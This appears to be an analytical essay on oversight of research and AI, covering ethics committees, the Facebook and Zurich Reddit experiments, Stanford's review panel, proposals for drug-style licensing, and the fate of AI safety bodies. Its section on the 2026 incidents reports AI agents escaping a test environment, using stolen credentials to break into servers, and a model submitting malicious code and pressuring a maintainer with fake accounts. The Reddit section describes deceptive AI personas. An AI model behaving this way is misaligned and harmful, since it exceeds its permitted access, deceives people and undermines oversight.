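### Studies, approvals, money and norms

A clinical trial has a protocol that fixes what the researchers will do, to how many people and for how long. Researchers on many university AI projects could write a similar protocol. A frontier model is harder to describe in advance, because people use the same model to write software, ask about their symptoms and run a business, and the company keeps changing it after release. The model might be very different six months after a committee approves it.

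Ethics committees typically review a project once, before it starts, but the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that many of AI's harms become visible only later. It recommends that high-risk projects go through several reviews, for instance when the team collects data and again before it publishes. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument about research in general: prior approval has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and committees should also look back at what happened. Adding later reviews would suit AI better than relying on a single early one, but they are of limited use once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because the company cannot recall the copies.

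It is also unclear when the approval should come. In a trial, the obvious time is before the first participant joins. An AI company might need permission before it trains a model, before its own staff use it, before it sells access, or before it lets the model act without supervision. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. But if the review waits until the company is ready to sell access, employees may already have relied on the model for months, and somebody may have stolen it. A serious scheme would probably require approval at more than one stage.

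The most important difference is funding. Government grants support much of the AI research at universities, but companies fund frontier models with revenue and investors' money. These companies could ignore a board whose only sanction was the loss of a federal grant.

AI developers also lack medicine's professional tradition. Bernstein and colleagues note that computing has no equivalent of a doctor's formal duty to act in the patient's interest and few ways to hold practitioners to account. It does have principles, and one review they cite found 63 different sets. This gap may matter less than it seems, because medicine had its codes and its duty to patients throughout the Tuskegee study. Review committees also operated for 25 years before the *Belmont Report*, so AI committees could presumably start without agreed principles.

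### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw. It withheld from one group some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and from another some that contained negative words. The first group then wrote slightly less positively and the second slightly less negatively, using about one fewer emotional word per thousand. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014. Many people were furious that the company had experimented on its users' moods without telling them.

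The review board at Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided it had nothing to review. Facebook had run the experiment itself and Hancock had seen only the results, never data that identified anyone, so in the board's view he had not engaged in research on human subjects. Facebook had no federal funding for the work, so it did not have to follow the Common Rule. For consent, the paper relied on the data policy that users accept when they open an account.

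Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, told *The Atlantic* that she had been concerned until the authors said their local board had approved the study. The board had decided only that the study was outside its responsibility, but Fiske took this as approval. As a result, no university ethics committee asked whether Facebook should have left out teenagers or people with depression, or told users about the experiment afterwards.

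A board with authority over the study might still have allowed it. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued at the time that a board could properly have approved it, since the Common Rule lets boards waive consent when the risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable. Facebook also constantly adjusts its feed for commercial reasons, and nobody outside the company reviews those changes. The company got into trouble because it published the study, and other companies may have concluded that it is safer not to publish theirs.

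In July 2014 the journal acknowledged that Facebook was not obliged to follow the Common Rule, but printed an expression of concern that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. In October Facebook announced research guidelines, staff training and a panel of its own employees for studies of sensitive matters such as emotions. Cornell stood by its decision, which was probably correct under the Common Rule.

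### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

An ethics committee did review a more recent experiment and noticed the main problems. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). They chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The Decoder reports that the researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments without users' knowledge.

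The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the forum's moderators in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers also had a second AI model guess users' age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, so that the comments could be tailored to them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* prints the instructions to that model, which included the false claim that the users had given informed consent.

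The ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the project in 2024. Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that it was one of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. The committee considered this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. A follow-up report by Retraction Watch found that the researchers did not follow this advice. They told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments.

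They could do this because the committee's opinions are not legally binding. Swiss law is stricter about medical research. According to the University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the faculty's guide for applicants, a project falls under the Human Research Act if it aims to produce general knowledge about diseases or the human body, whatever its methods. A study of political persuasion has a different aim, so it apparently needed only the faculty committee's advice. In the United States, a federally funded version would have counted as research on human subjects because the researchers interacted with the users, and a review board could have imposed binding conditions.

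The committee also seems not to have checked whether the researchers had followed its advice before they started posting. Requiring them to speak to the moderators first would probably have exposed the problem. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and listed studies the forum had taken part in. They also said OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method can't show whether an unsuspecting person changes her mind in a live argument, but a committee could reasonably have asked whether the study needed to show that.

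After the complaints, the university told the moderators that risks such as trauma were minimal and that the insights were too important to suppress. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, worried that people on the forum might stop arguing in good faith if they suspected they were talking to a machine. This kind of harm is difficult to assess for an ethics committee that considers participants one at a time, because the community may lose the trust it depends on even if each user loses very little.

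The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, Reddit banned the accounts, threatened legal action and improved its automated detection. SWI swissinfo.ch reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users.

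The faculty's procedure still has a weak point, because researchers decide for themselves whether to apply to the committee. They make this decision after completing a form, the *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), before they collect data. British universities often use a checklist too, but the Ada Lovelace Institute describes a version in which some answers automatically lead to a full review, for example if researchers plan to use a fake account to study an online community.

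Both experiments were ordinary research on people that happened to involve an algorithm, and a board with authority over them could have required changes. That is a good reason to close the gaps in research review, but closing them would do little about a model that harms people who were never in an experiment.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's panel was designed to review the harms that the long-range effects clause excludes. It began in 2020 with grant proposals to the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Applicants add a statement, typically a page long, on the risks the project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and on what the team will do about them. The institute first selects proposals on scientific merit. At least two panel members then read each selected proposal and rate their concern from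 1 to 5. Members come from fields including anthropology, medicine and computer science. They can recommend the proposal or first ask the researchers to respond. The institute releases the money only after the review is finished, and it makes the final decision if the panel recommends refusal.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects for a response, and eventually supported every proposal, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. Bernstein and colleagues counted how many of the 35 seed proposals raised each type of risk, first in the researchers' statements and then in the panel's comments.

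| Risk | Researchers | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or participants | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an ordinary review board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Too few affected people involved in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel's numbers are mostly lower because its members tended not to repeat what the researchers had already written. On 26 of the 35 proposals, they raised a risk the researchers had missed. In the second row, many applicants who were asked about society wrote about their participants instead, which shows how strongly the older model shapes people's thinking.

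One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. While writing the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger safeguards. They consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. A review board that followed the Common Rule might not have reviewed the project at all, and if it had, it would have had to disregard that danger.

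In a less impressive case, a team developing a sensor for stress at work acknowledged that employers or governments might use it for surveillance. After some discussion, the team satisfied the panel by promising to explain in its papers why the privacy features matter, though such an explanation is unlikely to deter an oppressive employer.

Of the 35 lead researchers on seed grants, 23 answered a survey. All of them were willing to go through the ethics review again, though 37 per cent of those who had not been asked for a response would do so only if required. About 58 per cent thought the review had influenced the design of their project, but that figure is imprecise because so few people answered. *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the study, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete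 change they had made, although six others expected the review to affect their work later.

These results are better evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review than that the review prevents harm. The people who ran the panel also wrote the study, some applicants had chosen the grant because of the review, and nobody had measured researchers' attitudes beforehand. It would take years to find out whether the funded projects did less harm than similar ones elsewhere.

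Eleven of the interviewees agreed, to varying degrees, that the Stanford panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, but five of them wanted it to try hard to improve the project first. Engineers were more doubtful. One feared that funding would come to depend on a combined score for scientific merit and social good. Another thought that a technology's danger was all the more reason to study it. A medical researcher was unsure how much authority the panel deserved, because an ordinary review board gets into serious trouble if it approves harmful studies, while the panel would face no comparable consequences.

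By November 2024 the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). It had found a risk of bias in 80 per cent of the projects and of deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* still required the statement. But the proposals' total value is small for this industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million.

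The arrangement also depends on the institute's goodwill, since no law requires the institute to keep it. On whether the panel threatens academic freedom, Bernstein and colleagues answer that researchers can always find money elsewhere. That is fair, but it means a determined researcher can avoid the review.

### Funders, committees and conferences

A national funder would be harder to avoid. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American computer science, to require applicants to address ethical and societal considerations where these apply. The text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Research Ethics*, gave NSF until August 2024 to change its instructions. After that date, NSF was still collecting ideas on how to do this through its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343*, which was open until 13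 December.

The requirement is also fairly weak. Applicants may state that they foresee no risks, and the foundation's director decides how much the matter counts. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) identified a related problem in funders' existing criteria, which covered benefits to society and so gave applicants little incentive to mention harms. The Stanford group has urged the foundation to ask about both.

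The European Union has shown that a large funder can review ethics routinely. In Horizon 2020, its research programme from 2014 to 2020, every proposal seriously considered for a grant went through an ethics procedure, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes. Applicants completed a checklist, and at least two outside experts examined any proposal that needed full screening. Only the most complex cases went on to a longer assessment. A similar filter would help at Stanford, where Bernstein and colleagues estimate that about half the proposals did not need professors' attention.

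The Ada Lovelace Institute would rather build on existing committees. It worked with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, and drew on published research, eight interviews and workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions. They described committees whose members are often unpaid and lack the time or training to judge AI projects. Some committees had approved research that claimed to detect homosexuality or criminality from images of people. The institute wants committees to ask for statements on societal impact and national research bodies to write a "Belmont 2.0" for AI.

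Giving more work to committees that already cannot cope would be risky, and American experience suggests that many would respond by adding another form. The institute also asks funders to pay for members' time and for outside experts, and without that money its other recommendations could do more harm than good. According to UKRI's *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council has incorporated the recommendations into its programme on responsible AI. That will mostly reach researchers who have already chosen to work on the subject.

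Conferences have some influence over companies, because company researchers want to publish there too. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, adopted ethics guidelines in 2021. That year it accepted several papers only on condition of changes and rejected one on ethical grounds. The organisers of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. But the research is finished by the time a conference reviews it, and a company can avoid review by keeping its work secret. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), which follows flagged papers through later resubmissions, notes that earlier studies looked at single rounds of review and did not examine whether the reviews changed the research.

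### Approval before sale, as for drugs

Drug regulators have a different kind of leverage from research funders. An American company may not test a new drug on people until it has given the FDA its laboratory data and a plan for the trials, and it may not sell the drug until the trials have convinced the FDA that it is safe and effective for a stated use. The FDA can therefore stop even a company that funds all its own research, because the company still needs approval to sell the drug.

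Andrew Tutt's 2017 paper *An FDA for Algorithms* proposed a federal agency that could keep the riskiest algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and worked. In 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. The Ada Lovelace Institute also used the FDA as a model that year in *Safe before sale*, twelve months after its report on ethics committees.

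Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that must convince a regulator has a reason to run tests it might otherwise skip, and the regulator can see results the company would rather keep private. A licensing agency would probably last, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has, but it would face the same pressure to approve more.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found several ways in which FDA-style approval fits AI badly. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, but an AI product is hard to define when a company updates its model every few weeks and other firms build on it. A trial can estimate how often a pill damages the liver, but nobody can estimate in the same way how often a model will help someone start an epidemic. Responsibility is also spread among the firms that train, adapt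 and deploy a model, and the model may harm people who never used it.

Drug regulators have also struggled with that last problem. The FDA approved opioid painkillers largely on evidence of how they helped patients who took them as directed, but many of the people who later died had not been prescribed them. In 2017 an expert panel commissioned by the FDA recommended that it consider such effects on the wider public when it judges opioids. An AI regulator would need that broader remit from the start, because preventing misuse by others would be one of its main purposes.

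Market approval also comes late. A company could train a dangerous model, use it internally and lose it to thieves without ever offering it for sale. The FDA addresses the equivalent risk by regulating trials as well as sales, so an AI regulator would probably need some authority over training and internal use. Pharmacies can take a drug off the shelf, but the regulator would have no practical way to withdraw a model whose weights are public.

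Delay can also do harm. The critics who blame review boards for deaths during slow approvals make the same complaint about the FDA, and holding up a useful AI model for a year could lead to deaths too. Large companies can afford long trials more easily than small ones, so a licence might protect the firms it was supposed to restrain. These objections are weaker if the requirement covers only the few most capable models, whose developers are already rich.

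Tests pose a harder problem, because sound approval decisions depend on reliable evidence. The FDA can demand a controlled trial because researchers broadly agree on what a good one looks like. Carpenter and Ezell therefore suggest that governments first gain experience with other kinds of AI regulation while evaluation methods improve. The FDA's requirements also developed gradually. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it added the requirement to prove that they worked.

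## How AI oversight bodies have fared so far

Neither the United States nor Britain requires companies to get approval before selling a frontier model. Each has a government institute that tests models with the developers' consent, and some companies have appointed outside advisers or created their own safety teams. All of these bodies are young, but several have already closed, for reasons similar to those that ended the old national ethics commissions.

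| Body | Founding event | Legal basis | Funding | Power to bind | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's independent reviewers (2016) | Launch of a business using patient records | Company decision | DeepMind | None, but could publish | Ended after Google took over the business |
| Axon's AI ethics board (2018) | Concern about AI in policing | Company decision | Axon | None | Nine members resigned in 2022 |
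| Google's external council (2019) | Staff protests over military AI | Company decision | Google | None | Closed after nine days |
| Meta's Oversight Board (2020) | Years of complaints about content decisions | Trust and company charter | Meta, through the trust | Rulings on individual posts | Still deciding cases in 2025 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team (2023) | No scandal | Company decision | A promised fifth of computing power | None | Dissolved in 2024 |
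| UK AI Security Institute (2023) | Rapid advances in chatbots | Part of a ministry, no statute | About £66 million a year | None | Growing |
| US centre, now called CAISSI (2023) | Rapid advances in chatbots | Part of a federal agency, no statute of its own | $10 million a year | None | No permanent head |
| Dutch algorithm directorate (2023) | Childcare benefits affair | Part of the statutory privacy regulator | Planned to reach €3.6 million in 2026 | Through the regulator's powers | Still reporting in 2025 |

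### Advisers whom a company can dismiss

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The year before, employees had protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and the company had responded with a set of AI principles. The council's eight members were to meet four times in 2019 and advise Google on applying those principles. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google closed the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

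A dispute over appointments also helped end the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee in 1989, though the process in Congress took years. Nothing at Google depended on its council's advice, so closing the council delayed no products and was easier than defending it.

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, gave its outside reviewers more resources. It was building an app called Streams to warn hospital staff about kidney injury, and the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given it access to about 1.6 million patients' records. In 2016 DeepMind asked a group of public figures to examine its health business. They were unpaid, but they had a budget, could commission audits and published an annual report. In 2017 the British privacy regulator found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. In their report the next year, the reviewers pressed DeepMind to be clearer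 about its business model and its ties to Google.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. It said its review panel had been designed for a British company and was unlikely to suit a global one. The reorganisation removed what the panel was reviewing, so its role ended without anyone having to dismiss the reviewers, who had done nothing wrong. This happened just as the relationship with Google that they had asked about became much closer.

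In 2019 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice against using face recognition on body cameras. In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

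The threat of resignation gave Axon's board some influence, because a company that advertises its ethics board looks bad when most of the members resign. But members can resign only once, and the company then chooses their successors. Axon later set up a new advisory council.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to make its Oversight Board, a panel of about twenty outsiders, less dependent on the company by paying for it through a trust. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The board began hearing cases in 2020. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta has to carry out the ruling within a week unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes. Meta may refuse, but it has to respond publicly within 60 days, much as the health secretary had to respond to the National Commission.

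The trust and the binding rulings probably help to explain why this board has outlasted the others, but its remit is narrow. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board. In April the board complained that the company had acted hastily. An AI company that accepted the same terms for its models would be giving up far more than Meta did, because a ruling that stopped a new model could cost it billions, while a ruling about one post costs Meta almost nothing. The trust will also run out of money eventually, and Meta can then decide whether to give the board more.

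### Safety teams inside the developers

A company's own safety staff can study models that outsiders never see, but the company controls their computing power, publications and jobs. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised the work 20 per cent of its computing power over four years. It broke up the team less than a year later, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian news report. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just announced that they were leaving. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to new products.

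Three months later Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned from OpenAI, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI were still there (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*). Kokotajlo was not a neutral source, since he had left because he no longer trusted the company, but the departures of well-known researchers were public.

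Some of the work continued, as OpenAI moved several team members to other groups and Leike went to Anthropic to do similar research. Lewis's agency data contain many such cases, in which a body closes and its staff carry on elsewhere. But after May 2024 no team remained to claim the promised computing power. Other large developers have made similar cuts. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products, and Meta split up its Responsible AI team that November. Both kept other staff working on the subject.

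In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers said the company had put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. In their letter, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

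OpenAI replied that the breach went beyond what the letter described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not explain what the breach was, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A developer does have secrets worth protecting, including some that would help attackers.

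Whoever is right, OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and decided the penalty. The researchers addressed their letter to the company's directors and three of the company's own safety and advisory bodies. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients. Staff who work with these evaluators every day therefore depend on their employer's view of what they may discuss.

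Internal review can still stop a product when the company's leaders accept the result. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a planned model, Astra 6.1, because internal tests found it did not meet safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Few outsiders could have run those tests, which is a good reason to have strong internal teams. But relying on them alone is risky, because another chief executive might have released the model.

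### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Officials said the American change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The American institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

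Neither institute has its own statute or the power to give companies orders. They differ mainly in money and standing. The British institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*. In October 2026, after several security incidents, the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American centre has received $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government loan brought its total for 2026 to about $15 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

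Both institutes get access to models by agreement. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with some or all safeguards removed so that it could test what the models were capable of. The British institute was testing the latest generation of models in October, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This is better access than most overseers of private research have had, but a company could withdraw it.

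Unlike most of the national ethics commissions, the American centre survived a change of president. In April 2026, however, the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. The next director resigned after a few months, and by November the head of the centre's parent agency was running it on an acting basis, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

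The centre also had little influence on the government's most drastic decision about AI models in 2026. The administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and later helped to reopen access to them. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before the block, and its director was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government evidently had the power to stop a model, but its main experts on testing models did not control how it was used.

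The administration then planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said this would bring them closer to where decisions were made. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money.

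Closeness to power has helped the British institute. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and it works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. The American centre may gain influence in the same way, but its findings now reach the public only if the White House wants them to. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for new models in 2026 listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. The comparison may be slightly unfair, since companies choose what to list and some of the American work is classified.

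The American centre's duties also conflict. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among them serving as the industry's main contact in government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The centre thus tests American models for danger while defending their makers abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same kind of conflict until Congress broke up the commission.

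A House bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year, though its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Lewis estimates that a statute roughly halves an agency's yearly risk of closure. This one might also help the centre attract staff, but it would not guarantee that the centre did anything. Congress also provided for a National AI Advisory Committee by law, but as of February 2026 the committee had not met in public since Trump returned to office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. A legal duty to publish evaluations would address the centre's current problem more directly than a guarantee of its existence.

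The British institute has no more legal protection than the American one. It has done well because successive ministers have wanted it, but a minister who did not want it could presumably cut it without an act of Parliament. Companies could carry on without it because it does not license anything, whereas fertility clinics needed their regulator in 2010.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A scandal over a government's use of algorithms helped to bring down a Dutch cabinet. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraudulently claiming childcare benefits and demanded the money back, often tens of thousands of euros from one family. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose claims for closer checks, and the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented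 injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

One cause was the response to an earlier scandal. In 2013 Dutch journalists reported that gangs were bringing people from Bulgaria to claim benefits and then leave. Politicians demanded tougher action, and the tax authority set up a team to look for organised fraud. Its methods caught many parents who had at most made a mistake on a form.

The main new oversight body, a directorate of the Dutch Data Protection Authority, opened in January 2023. It coordinates regulators' work on algorithms and publishes regular reports on the risks of algorithms. It started with a budget of €1 million a year. The government also opened a public register of algorithms, but did not legally require agencies to use it.

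The directorate received no power of its own to ban an algorithm. Its parent authority can order organisations to stop misusing personal data and can fine them. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it used nationality data in the childcare case. These powers have lasted because they come from the European Union's privacy law, which also requires member states to keep their privacy regulators independent. A Dutch government cannot repeal that law alone, although it could cut the directorate's budget.

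Adding the directorate to an existing regulator gave it legal protection that the British and American institutes lack, but also limited it to a privacy regulator's powers. The authority can fine a tax office for using nationality data unlawfully, but the fine is a weak deterrent because one part of the state pays it to another. The authority has much less power to act when an algorithm is unfair but handles the data lawfully.

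### What the incidents of 2026 have produced

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. The Australian prime minister complained that the company took "way too long" to tell his government.

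That July, during one of the British institute's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It reported that no harm resulted and gave its account in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic published a separate assessment.

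The institute deserves credit for publishing its findings, especially when the American centre was publishing so little. But the institute was investigating its own test, and Anthropic its own model, whereas the Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions at plants it does not own or run.

Britain's October budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). This is the clearest example so far of the 2026 incidents leading to a new, funded institution. The unit would need authority over government laboratories as well as companies to investigate a case like the one in July. It is far too early to know whether it will last.

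In the United States, the strongest response came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an agency founded in 1914. It opened an inquiry that summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each 50-page subpoena covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was presenting its share offering to investors.

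The FTC has investigators and, unlike either AI institute, can compel companies to hand over evidence. But its authority here concerns unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. Hugging Face was not a customer OpenAI had misled, so the FTC may have to argue that the companies misdescribed their safeguards to their users.

The FTC's motives are also open to suspicion. The president can now dismiss its members at will, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected more than its share of government scrutiny. The incidents justify an investigation, but an agency protected from the president could more easily show that it had chosen its targets based on the evidence.

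On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House Accord, promising internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by senior officials, to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

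The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A US cabinet member took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on common limits on risk.

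Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the official text, commits its signatories to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties but mentioned a public directory of non-sensitive test results. If somebody pays staff to run that directory, it could become the most useful part of the declaration. Two weeks later, as Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, though this is only a request so far.

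Promises of this kind sometimes lead to binding rules. NIH's internal rules of 1953 were followed by the order of 1966 and the Act of 1974, but the process took twenty-one years. The White House Accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Until such promises become law, a company that breaks one made in Paris or Washington risks little more than embarrassment.

Five months is also a short time to judge. Congress took two years to pass a law after the Tuskegee story appeared, and the public was already paying attention to AI by the autumn of 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll at the November elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The Democrats won both chambers. A group of House members from both parties has formed an AI caucus that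 plans to assess incidents as they happen, using its members' contacts in industry and government. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

### Drafting laws before the next scandal

Legislators who wait for a scandal have to write the law before public attention fades. The history of the National Research Act suggests that this favors existing drafts and practices. Congress could put review committees into law because they were already familiar, but it left out the untried national board that the Tuskegee panel wanted. Preparation alone was not enough, since Senator Humphrey's bill was also ready and still failed.

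Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects something similar for AI. He told Transformer that change often comes in short bursts of legislation after long quiet periods, perhaps when "some people get hurt". If so, details are best settled in the quiet periods. The House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363 in June 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a month later, and at a hearing that same week Obernolte could cite it as a reason to act. In November the Associated Press still put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, so having a bill ready had not yet increased it.

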